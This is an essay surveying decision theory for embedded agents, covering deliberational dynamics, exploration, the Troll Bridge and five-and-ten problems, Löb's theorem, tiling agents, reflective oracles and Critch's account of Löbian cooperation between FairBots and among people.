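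Huttegger objects to the assumption that she stops learning when the options tie. Her choice still carries some information about the box, so she has more to find out about her own attitudes. In Huttegger's model, the gap therefore keeps closing throughout deliberation, whichever way she is leaning. If each stage halved it, taking one box would look better until the tenth halving, which would leave a gap of about 0.0008. From then on, taking both would look better, and she would become steadily more confident of doing so. Huttegger shows that, provided the gap closes, the evidential reasoner comes to agree with the causal one about taking both boxes, wherever she starts.

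Huttegger calls the proposal modest. It requires the agent to learn, by deliberating, nearly everything about the box that she could learn from her choice. If she believes that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she could discover by thinking, the gap may remain and she may take one box. Huttegger doesn't consider this belief irrational, but an agent who holds it does not see herself as acting with integrity, which Huttegger defines as choosing purely on the basis of one's beliefs, desires and an accepted decision rule.

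David Lewis objected to the original argument on the grounds that people with imperfect self-knowledge also need a theory of choice. Huttegger answers that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, not to advise people who can't fully apply them. That aim is reasonable for settling a dispute between theories, but an embedded agent is in the position Lewis described, because it is too small to contain a complete model of itself.

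The argument also requires a predictor who relies on the agent's reasons for choosing and doesn't simply carry out the same calculation. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent's own program, and a short proof from the code makes the two probabilities 1 and 0. An agent that accepts the proof can't make these probabilities equal, however well it understands its attitudes.

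Khan shows that it also fails to carry over to Tereza's problem. For an evidential reasoner, staying and fleeing are equally good when P(Aleppo | stay) and P(Aleppo | flee) add up to 0.9, where "Aleppo" means that Death goes there. Khan supposes that self-knowledge moves the two probabilities towards each other by equal amounts, since Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum therefore stays the same, so her starting beliefs determine the outcome. If she begins with 0.01 and 0.99, both probabilities reach 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, and she becomes certain that she will stay. If she begins with 0.01 and 0.85, both reach 0.43, and she becomes certain that she will flee. A causal reasoner would remain undecided in both cases. Khan finds that the two theories agree only if the different parts of deliberation happen to run at exactly the right speeds.

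### Learning by doing something else

An agent can also learn about its options by trying them. Under forced random exploration, or epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action with at least a small probability, even if it thinks the action is bad. An agent that wrongly believes the ten-dollar bill is worth nothing will sometimes take it anyway and get $10. Demski and Garrabrant expect that if an agent plays enough similar games this way, it can eventually learn what its other actions lead to.

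This works only if the agent can't foresee when it will explore. If it knows that it explores on every hundredth round, it can prove that it will act as usual on the other ninety-nine, and the spurious proofs return. It can also treat the hundredth round as a special case, and conclude that the ten is worth $10 on exploration rounds and nothing on the rest. The agent can keep its exploration unpredictable by taking a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

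Exploration is close to the chicken rule. *Troll Bridge* sets out the steps from one to the other: an agent may take an action because it has proved that it won't, because it gives the action probability 0, because it gives it a probability below some small threshold, or because a random device selects it. The chicken rule keeps every action logically possible for the agent, while exploration ensures that the agent has some experience of every action.

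But the agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that explores is applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the agent's code. The agent may get away with stealing as a rare experiment, because the interviewer can't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a single anomaly. The agent therefore learns that stealing is to its advantage. If it then makes stealing its normal practice, the interviewer will see that it is a thief and turn it away.

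Trying more thefts at random would not correct the mistake, because the agent would learn only what random thefts lead to. It wants to know what would happen if it were disposed to steal.

### Crossing safely for years, then stopping

An agent at the troll's bridge cannot learn whether crossing is safe by trying it a few times, because crossing at random counts as crossing for a stupid reason. In the version for agents that explore, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as an experiment or if the agent's logic is inconsistent. The payoffs stay the same.

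The earlier argument from Löb's theorem still works. If an agent has a proof that crossing in a certain round yields −10, it would cross in that round only as an experiment or because its beliefs had broken down, and in both cases the troll blows up the bridge.

This argument assumes that the agent finds the proof, which takes time. A more realistic agent might use logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them as it calculates. It might start by giving "the trillionth digit of pi is 7" a probability of about 10 per cent, then move to 0 or 1 after working out the digit. The method treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a statement has a proof, its probability approaches 1 in the long run.

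An agent based on logical induction that faces a series of troll bridges may cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time and apparently learning that crossing is safe, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. *Troll Bridge* reports this result but omits the derivation, which is more complicated than the argument above.

The record of safe crossings doesn't protect the agent, because it comes from earlier rounds. If the agent's logic is sound, there was never a proof that crossing would yield −10 in a round where it crossed and got 10. The proof applies to later rounds, where it is self-fulfilling. Exploration doesn't help either. Once the agent no longer chooses to cross, it crosses only as an experiment, and the troll blows up the bridge each time, so its new experience is consistent with the proof. These experiments make crossing look worse than it is, whereas the security guard's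 made stealing look better than it was.

*Troll Bridge* contrasts this with an agent that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning. That agent may also come to avoid the bridge if its early crossings are experiments. But if it starts out confident enough in crossing, it crosses from the first round, gets 10 and keeps crossing. A logical reasoner can begin with the same confidence and the same good results, then lose both because it accepts an argument against crossing.

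### Agents that predict themselves and each other

The agents discussed so far predict their own acts to choose well in a particular problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes self-prediction the basis of a general theory. It starts from Hutter's ideal learner, AIXI, which predicts only what it will observe. The agents in the new theory also predict their own actions, so each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent in it.

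An agent of this kind has to be uncertain about itself, and it can learn about other agents by learning about itself. Like AIXI, it assigns a higher prior probability to simpler universes. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both similar agents. The agent therefore expects from the start, to some degree, that others will behave as it does, even though it hasn't seen their code.

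To learn reliably, the agent must also give the true universe some initial probability, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents of the same kind. Each agent has to predict the others while they predict it, so none can finish its prediction first.

The theory handles this with a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues constructed in 2015. The oracle answers questions such as "is this program more than 50 per cent likely to output 1?", even if the program tosses coins or itself consults the oracle. Suppose a program asks this question about itself and does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, making the answer wrong. Always answering no would fail in the same way. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is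 exactly at the threshold, here 50 per cent. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer counts as wrong. Tereza's probabilities settled in much the same way, at a point where her prediction no longer undermined itself.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with such an oracle, their universal agents satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, so the agents' predictions of one another are consistent. They also prove that agents that satisfy this condition come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts in the best way given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

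This makes cooperation possible for agents running similar algorithms. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If an agent thinks the other will act as it does with probability r, cooperating is worth 2r, and defecting is worth r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r. Cooperating is better if r is above 0.75. For an agent playing its exact copy, r is 1, so it cooperates and gets 2. Under classical game theory, which treats the choices as independent, it should defect.

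Self-knowledge has opposite effects in this theory and in Huttegger's. In Newcomb's problem, Huttegger's agent learns about her own attitudes until her choice is no longer evidence about the predictor's. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues keep treating their choices as evidence about what others will do. This suits programs that share code, for the same reason that Slepnev's predictor is a problem for Huttegger's approach. It is also a form of evidential decision theory, so Demski's complaint about agents that treat their actions like observations applies to it.

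The equilibrium result guarantees only a subjective equilibrium, one relative to the agents' own beliefs, and the agents test those beliefs mainly through the actions they actually take. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent could correctly predict that it will take the five and get $5, and still be wrong about what it would get by taking the ten. Meulemans and colleagues also define an equilibrium that uses the true similarities between agents, but their guarantee doesn't cover it.

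### When does a prediction become a decision?

At the end of her deliberation, Tereza is 45 per cent confident that she will flee, but she hasn't yet acted. Armendt treats her as facing a tie that she has to break in some further way. If Skyrms's probabilities are only beliefs about what she will do, his theory leaves out the step from those beliefs to an act. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, considers this a serious gap, because decision theory should connect people's beliefs and desires with their behaviour, not just with more beliefs.

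One reply is that a state of indecision is more than a belief, and can itself cause an act, with the chance of each act matching the agent's inclination towards it. Schwarz finds a difficulty here too. Suppose travel is free, survival is worth 0 and death −10, and Tereza is evenly torn. Skyrms values her indecision at −5, the average of the two acts' expected values. But if Death can foresee which city her indecision will lead her to, she is sure to die, so it is worth −10. Since she doesn't know which city he will be in, deciding on either one would seem to give her an even chance of survival. So she has a reason to decide, but as soon as she does, she has a reason to have decided on the other city. A commenter replied that indecision isn't one of her options. Schwarz agreed, but held that a theory that can leave people undecided must still take into account how bad indecision is for them.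 Schwarz was unsure what Tereza should do.

Skyrms's theory could also include a rule that the agent performs an act once it is certain that it will. This doesn't help Tereza, who never becomes certain, but it seems to give the right result in the choice between the two bills. Under Skyrms's dynamics, the agent becomes more confident of taking the ten only because ten dollars is more than five. By the time it is certain, its prediction reflects the result of comparing its options.

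The rule by itself doesn't require the certainty to come from such a comparison. An agent might become certain by studying its past behaviour, as the friend with the windfall did when he predicted that he would gamble it away, or by finding a proof that it will take the five. If it then took the five because it was certain that it would, it would have predicted its action correctly without deciding on it. The exploration rule, which makes an agent do something else when it is too sure of what it will do, also applies whether or not the agent became sure by finding that the act was worth doing.

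## Why do descriptions of proof search seem foreign to someone deciding?

Alex Flint retold the five-and-ten problem as a parable about a self-driving car, to explain it to people who had not followed the formal version. A passenger wants to arrive as early as possible. The fast road would get the car there at 1 pm and the slow road at 2 pm. The car has an accurate map and an accurate model of its own program, which works like this:

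1. List every sentence of the form "if the car takes the fast road it arrives at x, and if it takes the slow road it arrives at y", where x and y can each be 1, 2 or 3 pm.
2. Shuffle the list.
3. Go through the list, looking for a proof of each sentence that is at most a million characters long.
4. On finding a proof, stop and take the road that has the earlier arrival time in that sentence.

The first of the nine sentences happens to give 3 pm for the fast road and 2 pm for the slow one. As with the two bills, Löb's theorem yields a spurious proof of that sentence, so the car takes the slow road and the passenger arrives an hour late.

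Flint tells this as a fairy tale and blames the program on alien engineers. But the engineers may have had a sensible aim, because a car's own program affects when it arrives. If this car took left turns quickly and right turns slowly, it should choose a route with few right turns. A car that could analyze its own program would choose such a route without a rule about turns.

### Readers who still found it beside the point

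Some readers said the parable finally made the problem clear to them. Another followed the argument but did not see why it mattered, and wondered whether the builders had been trying to make the car pick a route at all. This reader thought it obvious that nothing can contain a perfect model of both itself and anything else, and compared the program to one that calls itself forever, a mistake schoolchildren learn to avoid.

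Flint answered that the program loops through a finite list of proofs and never calls itself. A computer can also store its own circuit diagram, and a program can store its own source code. The reader objected that a diagram leaves out a great deal, such as the temperature of each component, and that a brain that modelled itself atom by atom would have no atoms left for other thoughts. Flint agreed, but replied that engineers design computers so that people can predict their behaviour without tracking atoms. The car's self-model was good enough for every prediction it needed, and a perfect model would have sent it down the same road. The parable is about how the car uses its self-model, so the impossibility of a perfect one is no objection to it.

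Another reader thought the programmers had made an ordinary error, using the logician's "if" where they meant that one thing would happen if another did, and asked why this deserved more attention than any other bug. Flint accepted that the logical "if" does not capture the everyday one. The diagnosis seems right to that extent, but fixing the bug requires knowing what to write instead, and there is still no satisfactory formal replacement. Flint also thought the program should look compelling at first. It considers each action, tries to prove where it leads, and picks the best, so its complete failure is surprising. Flint regretted not making this clearer.

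The most technical critic found a mistake in Flint's first version, in which the car looked for a proof that each sentence was consistent with its model of the world. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system can never prove this, so the search would always have failed, and Flint rewrote the step. The critic also argued that Löb's theorem does not apply to a search that stops at a million characters. Flint responded by citing Critch's version of the theorem, which covers limited searches. Critch assumed that a system can verify a proof using a second proof whose length grows only in proportion to the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives the same version from a weaker assumption, which allows the second proof to grow faster, for example with the square of the first proof's length. Whether a million characters is above the theorem's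 threshold still depends on the proof system.

Flint's answers show that such a car is possible, but they don't explain why it seems to choose a road so differently from a person. Four features of proof search contribute to this impression, and each may reflect a fault in the theory or only in the way people present it.

### A shuffled list

If the shuffled list had started with the sentence that follows from the map, the same car would have proved that sentence and taken the fast road. So whether the passenger is on time depends on the order of the list, which has nothing to do with the roads. A driver who learned that she had turned left because a certain sentence came up first would not recognise this as her reason.

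People's thoughts also come in some order, and the first can have too much influence. But a shopper who realises that she prefers a coat only because she tried it on first will usually regard this as a bias and look at the others again. The car's program gives the order this influence by design. This is a fault in the theory, and describing the program in more familiar terms would not fix it.

The fault does not affect agents such as Slepnev's first one, which finishes its search before it compares payoffs. A limit on the search is easier to accept, since someone with ten minutes to book a flight also has to stop thinking, though the deadline gives her no reason to choose one flight over another. But Slepnev's agent also needs its limit to keep it from proving what it will do before it has compared its options, and no traveller sets a deadline for that purpose.

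### A fact to find out

In the car's proof, "the car takes the slow road" is an intermediate step toward a conclusion about arrival times, whereas a driver at a junction has to decide which road to take.

Demski and Garrabrant describe someone trying to map the final route of an unfinished road, whose builders will look at the map and deliberately build a different route. No map can be accurate, because the map is part of the world and affects which road gets built. Flint's car is more like a mapmaker whose builders follow the map. Any route that mapmaker draws will be accurate, but they would do better to ask where the road should go.

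Some of the foreignness comes from notation. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) calculate the expected value of an action by supposing that the agent takes it. They warn that this looks like supposing a contradiction if the agent will in fact take another action, and ask readers to treat the agent's name in their formula as a term in the agent's own language, so that the supposition means something like "I do this". An agent that doesn't yet know what it will do can suppose this without contradicting anything it knows. When a theorist writes "agent()==1" instead, the "I" is lost, and the choice looks like a calculation whose answer is already fixed.

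Using the word "I" would not help Flint's car, however, because the car can identify its own program, substitute it for "I", and continue with the same proof. To prevent this, a theory has to represent the agent's options differently from other facts.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, models the decisions an agent can make. Someone who falls out of a helicopter can't change where she is going, but a hiker at a junction can turn either way, in the sense that she would decide differently if her beliefs or desires were different. This is compatible with determinism. In the model, each decision open to the agent has a label in its system of probabilities. The label doesn't describe a movement, an intention or a brain state, and the agent learns what tends to follow when it chooses that label. A robot might learn that choosing one label moves it left 80 per cent of the time and leaves it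 in place the other 20 per cent, perhaps because the floor is slippery.

The labels are logically independent of all ordinary statements about the world, so the agent cannot rule out a label by proving something about the world. Schwarz suggests this might explain why people feel they must treat their choices as interventions that ordinary physical laws do not govern, but leaves open whether it justifies the feeling.

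A formal theory therefore doesn't have to treat the agent's act as a theorem, and proof-based theories are at fault for doing so. But the labels are less useful to an agent that faces the two bills only once and has no experience to learn from, because it would have to work out from its own code what each label leads to. Once it connects the label for taking the ten with what its program returns, a proof that the program returns 5 rules out that label too.

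### Cutting the agent out of the picture

The reader who compared the car to an endless program also suspected that the car was deciding by evaluating its own choice, when it should have removed itself from each possibility. A theorist removes the agent when describing a decision problem, but an embedded agent cannot simply copy that step.

In *Coherent Care*, Demski distinguishes three ways to approach decision theory. A theorist may advise an agent that has certain beliefs and available actions. A theorist may instead think like a designer, who treats a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns what happens and how well it went. Or a theorist may be a naturalist, who observes agents as they are and cannot swap one for another.

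Advice and design can conflict, as in a card game Demski and Garrabrant describe. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true belief, and he reasons well about how Alice plays.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
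|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards only | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show a card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If Alice draws a low card, an adviser who considers only that moment will tell her to show it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so a designer will prefer an Alice who never shows her cards.

In *Coherent Care*, Demski rejects the compromise that the adviser is asking about acts and the designer about policies, so both are right. The parts of an agent normally serve common purposes, as a shark's skin helps it glide through the water and its heart pumps its blood. Good advice should therefore not set one of an agent's decisions against another. Advice to show the low card does this, because it helps Alice in one case but harms her more in the other.

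A designer's view of one's own choices is not foreign to someone deciding, since card players understand it well. Alice can take this view because she knows from the rules how her losses depend on her policy. The design view in *Coherent Care* gives the theorist the same advantage. The decision problem can depend on what the procedure would do in various situations but not on its code, so the procedure affects the world only through its answers. An embedded agent has no guarantee that its effects are limited in this way.

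Any statement of a decision problem has to separate the agent from everything else, and for textbook problems this is only a matter of presentation. A theory of embedded agents should also explain how the agent finds a substitute for that separation, and that explanation is missing. Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that no such separation is correct and that agents invent their own account of what would follow from each action. They reply that this would not remove the mystery, because real agents still reach their decisions somehow.

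### Trusting one's own reasoning

A driver may remember working out this morning that the northern road was quicker, and take it without working it out again. An agent that acts only on proofs in PA cannot rely in the same way on a reliable note that it proved P this morning. To get from the note to P, it needs the step "if P is provable, then P is true", and by Löb's theorem PA proves this only if it proves P itself. So the agent still has to check a saved copy of the proof or find it again.

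The problem is worse for future reasoning. Suppose the agent is considering whether to build a successor, or to leave its own program unchanged for tomorrow. It would like to argue that the later agent will act only on what it proves, and that whatever it proves will be true. PA cannot prove the second claim. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust the later agent the Löbian obstacle. The title refers to agents whose successors repeat their design, like tiles on a floor. An agent could prove that a successor with a weaker system was sound, but if each successor also built a weaker one, the systems would weaken with every generation.

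The agent cannot come to believe that its own system is sound, as people do, by adding "everything PA proves is true" as an axiom. This fails for the same reason as adding PA's consistency did, since the stronger system does not establish that proofs using the new axiom are sound. An axiom stating that the whole system is sound, including the axiom itself, would make the system inconsistent.

A person's confidence in her reasoning may be a readiness to act on her conclusions as she reaches them, rather than an extra belief. A proof-based agent has that readiness too, since it acts when it finds a suitable proof, without first proving that its proofs are reliable. The obstacle appears only when the agent reasons about its own reasoning, which it must do to endorse its way of choosing.

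*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in philosophy, game theory and computer science rely on. In these logics, an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. If the language also allows sentences that refer to the agent's own beliefs, Löb's theorem follows. The logics then become inconsistent, because they also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or that it never believes a contradiction. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid the problem. So the theory is at fault, but the fault also affects models of reasoners that seem much more familiar than Flint's car.

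### What an agent that maximizes expected value can trust

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this result to study agents that maximize expected value. They define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance to fix in advance how that self will respond to some situation, it would not prefer to do so.

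They concentrate on updateless decision theory because agents that follow the causal or evidential theory often have reason to restrict their own later choices. In one of their examples, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, a causal or evidential agent sees only a loss of $10 and refuses, so its earlier self would have wanted to force it to pay. An updateless agent pays without being forced.

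The first theorem is about an updateless agent that chooses a whole policy at once, with a response for every situation. The theorem assumes that only outward behaviour affects the outcome, so self-modification earns no reward in itself. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is worth just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything in advance, so the agent already knows every choice its later self will make and has no need to trust it.

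An agent that chooses one response at a time does need to trust itself, and sometimes it shouldn't. Suppose it presses a red or a green button on two occasions without remembering the other press. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the other press is red with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is more than two-thirds. It could then get $5 when $10 was available, and would benefit from forcing itself to press green. The second theorem assumes that the agent faces no such traps. Demski and colleagues concede that this comes close to assuming what they wanted to explain, which is that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

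In the third theorem, the agent knows that it will always take the action with the highest expected value, but not which action that will be. It can reason that forcing a particular response would be no better than leaving the choice to its later self, which it expects to make the best response. This is much closer to ordinary self-trust than anything in a proof search is. Someone going to an auction next week may likewise see no point in fixing her bids today if she expects to bid sensibly when she gets there.

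The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not set off others. The agent must also value "whatever I will choose" at least as highly as the best option it could specify now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax this requirement. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, modifying itself can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone, and the paper argues that the average error disappears as the agent learns. The 2025 theorems are sketches, and their extension to agents with limited computing power is still a conjecture.

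All the expected values in these theorems are the agent's own, so an agent that wrongly believes the ten-dollar bill is worth nothing will expect its later self to take the five and will see no reason to interfere. The theorems help with the test of endorsement by showing how an agent could stand by its way of choosing, but an agent can pass that test and still choose badly.

### Models that nobody could run

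Some of the foreignness may not matter. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a model nobody could run can still explain something about programs people run. This is a good answer to the reader of Flint's parable who objected that many important decisions would be unprovable or take far too long to prove. A search through a million characters of proof can represent deliberation, as a frictionless slope can represent a hill.

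But Demski and Garrabrant add that whatever makes a model impossible to run can also make it too unlike the thing it is supposed to explain. We can learn from AIXI, the ideal learner, about the part of real thinking that resembles its calculations. Embedded agents also have to solve problems that AIXI never faces, and more computing power would not turn those into the problems AIXI solves. The defence of proof search has the same limit, because ignoring the cost of thinking gives us a driver who can consider everything at once, but not one who picks a road according to which sentence comes first.

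### Does a decision theory have to guide anyone?

Schwarz doubts that decision theory is "usefully understood as a theory of conscious decision-making". A marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind is choosing among thousands of slightly different postures. He could not describe most of them, but he controls which one he adopts, and his choice reflects his goals and information. On this view, a decision theory should identify the option that best fits the agent's goals and information, regardless of what the agent is thinking.

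The agent's point of view still matters in this account, because it limits how a theorist may describe the options. Suppose a walker finds a blueberry bush but thinks its berries are equally likely to be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. Eating a blueberry is worth 1 to her, and eating a tutsan berry is worth −10. If the theorist describes her option as "eat a blueberry", it is worth 1 and she should eat. If the option is "eat a berry from this bush", it is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 and she should not. Schwarz holds that the second description is right, because the first contains information she doesn't have.

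Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, allow a decision theory to use some facts that the agent cannot access. People are often unsure of their own beliefs and desires. In one of their examples, Jane's degree of belief that it will rain is exactly 50 per cent, but she is only 50 per cent confident that it is. She can take a bet that pays her $2 if her degree of belief is not 50 per cent and costs her $1 if it is. By her own estimate, the bet is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she should take it according to the usual theories. But her degree of belief is 50 per cent, so she is certain to lose.

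They propose that a theory should evaluate Jane's options as if she knew her actual beliefs, desires and available acts, even though she doesn't. She would then refuse the bet. Engineers who could not give a robot complete self-knowledge could still build it to choose this way, and it would do better.

An obvious objection is that such an agent may have no idea why she acts as she does. The philosopher Frank Jackson wrote that a guide to action has to be present to the agent's mind, as "a story from the inside". Isaacs and Levinstein admit that their agent would bet her life, for a nickel, that her beliefs are what they in fact are, and might expect to die as a result. They reply that the usual theories are no better as guides when people are unsure what their own beliefs are. Someone may be very confident that it will rain and have no idea how confident she is. Under the usual theories,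 she should accept an even bet on rain, but that advice depends on a degree of belief that she can't identify. They conclude that since all agents act to some extent without knowing their own minds, an agent might as well be one who wins her bets.

This reply doesn't account for a difference between the two bets. The woman who bets on rain doesn't need to know how confident she is. She can think "it is going to rain", which is a good reason to take the bet. But nothing she could think of would count in favour of staking her life for a nickel. So only the first bet passes the test of reasons, even though she can't carry out the theorist's calculation for either. Isaacs and Levinstein can set this difference aside because, for them, following a theory only means doing what it prescribes, for whatever reason.

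That may be all an engineer needs. Slepnev's agent is a good design by this standard, although its success depends on the consistency of PA, which it cannot prove. Flint's car has an accurate model of itself and could show its passenger every line of the proof, so lack of access isn't the problem. But if the passenger asked why they had taken the slow road, the proof would contain no fact about the fast road that made it the worse choice.

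## Can self-referential proofs be retold as ordinary reasoning?

The passenger in Flint's car could check every line of the car's proof without recognising it as a way to choose a road. But Andrew Critch, who proved the version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, thinks such proofs sometimes describe how people decide. A couple of dozen people had asked whether the theorem might explain how humans naturally cooperate, and Critch answered "probably sometimes". Critch also matched the steps of the theorem's proof with the thoughts of someone who senses that a group is about to do something together.

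### The proof, step by step

To prove Löb's theorem, we assume that PA proves □c → c and show that PA then proves c. The proof uses three facts about provability, which the philosopher Graham Priest sets out in an essay in Inference (2021):

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- PA proves that if A → B and A both have proofs, then B has one too.
- PA proves □A → □□A, which means that if A has a proof, so does the statement that A is provable.

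The proof also needs a self-referential sentence Ψ that amounts to "if Ψ is provable, then c". PA can express Ψ using a trick much like the one that lets a program reconstruct its own code.

In Critch's version, c is the expectation that everyone in the group will cooperate. The box means that a feeling "checks out", that is, it survives whatever checking the person gives it.

| Step | PA proves | Reason | Critch's counterpart |
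|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → c) | Construction of Ψ | I have a tentative feeling about this group: if the feeling checks out, we will all cooperate. |
| 2 | □Ψ → □c | Explained below | The feeling contains little except the idea of our cooperating. If it checks out, so does the expectation that we will. |
| 3 | □c → c | Assumption of the theorem | If I could confirm that we were going to cooperate, I would feel that I belonged to a team and want to do my share. The others are the same. |
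| 4 | □Ψ → c | Steps 2 and 3 | I am becoming more optimistic. |
| 5 | Ψ | Steps 1 and 4 | The feeling is no longer tentative, and I believe it. |
| 6 | □Ψ | Step 5 | It checks out. |
| 7 | c | Steps 4 and 6 | So we are going to cooperate. |

For step 2, suppose that Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ has a proof too. Since Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → c, that conditional also has a proof, and PA can combine the two to prove c.

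Critch does not present this as a theorem about people, who may have all the earlier feelings and still not cooperate. The feeling in step 1 is also unusual because it is about its own correctness. *Open technical problem* observes that readers don't mind when a document mentions its own aims but balk at a sentence that refers only to itself, perhaps because they want it to have some other content first, which Ψ almost entirely lacks.

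The assumption in step 3 keeps the argument from proving every statement. Suppose Ψ were the sentence "if Ψ is true, then c". Step 3 would become "if c is true, then c", which nobody can deny, and the argument would establish any c, such as Priest's example that Julius Caesar was a frog. This is Curry's paradox. Most logicians blame the paradox on its assumptions about truth and see nothing wrong with Löb's proof. Priest is less sure, because to prove something, in the everyday sense, is to establish it, so □c → c seems true for every c because of what "prove" means. He therefore suspects one of the rules of logic that the two arguments share.

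Critch's version needs the same protection. If a person believed that everything she had checked must be true, she would accept step 3 for every c and could convince herself of anything. In *Forever Undecided*, the logician Raymond Smullyan calls such a reasoner conceited. A conceited visitor comes to an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and an islander tells him that he will never believe the islander is a knight. The visitor reasons that if the islander were a knave, the statement would be false, so he would at some point believe the islander was a knight. Since the visitor thinks he never believes anything false, the islander would then be a knight after all. He concludes that the islander is a knight, which makes the statement false and the islander a knave. A visitor who didn't assume he was infallible would have avoided the mistake.

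### An implicit invitation

Critch has another version of the proof that uses statements instead of feelings. Here the box means that something is implicit, or follows from what you know. You are hoping for a party invitation, but the host writes only that if you are implicitly invited, then you are invited.

Now consider the sentence "If this sentence is implicit, then you are invited." Suppose it is implicit. Then you can work out that it is, and combine this with the sentence itself to work out that you are invited. Your invitation is therefore implicit, so according to the host's message, you are invited. You have now shown that if the sentence is implicit, you are invited, which is the sentence itself. You used only things you know, so the sentence is implicit, and you are therefore invited.

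The host's message serves as step 3. It is believable because hosts can invite people just by saying so, and ordinary invitations refer to themselves when they use the word "hereby". If the host had written that it would be sunny if sunshine were implicit, the same steps would lead to the conclusion that it will be sunny, but you would have no reason to believe the message. The self-referential part of the argument is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from whether anyone can make the assumption true.

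### Expecting cooperation and proving it

Critch makes two claims about human cooperation. Cooperation is *functionally Löbian* when people expect to cooperate and this expectation causes them to do so. This requires only the theorem's assumption and conclusion to match what happens. Cooperation is *procedurally Löbian* when a person's mental steps also follow the proof.

Plenty of cooperation is neither. Someone may feed a hungry neighbour and expect nothing back, or collect a colleague every morning only because it is her job. A tit-for-tat player copies the other player's last move and need not expect anything. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes strategies such as tit-for-tat as inflexible and lacking the human ability to infer what others are thinking. Other cases are unclear. Suppose Critch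 tries to be slightly nicer to Bob than Bob is to him, and starts at 6 out of 10 because Bob seems to be at 5. Bob moves to 7, Critch to 8, and so on until both reach 10. Each may be repaying past kindness, counting on more of it, or both.

Critch estimates from introspection that about 40 per cent of Critch's own intuitive cooperation in groups is functionally Löbian and about 10 per cent is procedurally Löbian. Critch says that no systematic psychological study supports the account, and does not know what the figures would be for other people.

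An experimenter could test the functional claim fairly easily by changing what people expect of one another and seeing whether they cooperate more. The procedural claim is much harder to test, because Critch would behave the same way after noticing a friendly mood and joining in, without ever having a feeling like Ψ. Critch also knew the proof very well before looking for its steps in experience, which makes them easier to find there.

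### Why two FairBots cooperate

The formal case behind the analogy is FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if it finds a proof that its opponent will. Let c be the statement that two FairBots playing each other both cooperate. If c had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and so would cooperate itself, making c true. PA can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem c has a proof, and both programs cooperate. If the proof searches are limited, the argument needs Critch's bounded version of the theorem.

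Earlier programs could cooperate by checking whether the opponent's code was identical to their own. This check is fragile, since adding a comment to one copy or translating it into another programming language would make both defect. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, so two differently written FairBots can cooperate. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

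*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* describes being able to follow this proof but not to imagine being one of the players. Mutual suspicion seems as consistent as mutual trust: I might defect because you might, and you might defect because I might. Löb's theorem rules this out, but nothing in the players' view of each other seems to explain why.

The explanation is in FairBot's code, which requires a proof to cooperate but not to defect. If a program instead defects when it proves that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, then by the same argument two copies of it both defect. A person in Critch's group might also find that her suspicions are correct, and the proof gives her no reason to start from the hopeful feeling. In Critch's account, she starts from it because the group has begun to seem wholesome to her.

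### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a result that can replace Löb's theorem in arguments like this one. Payor's lemma states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

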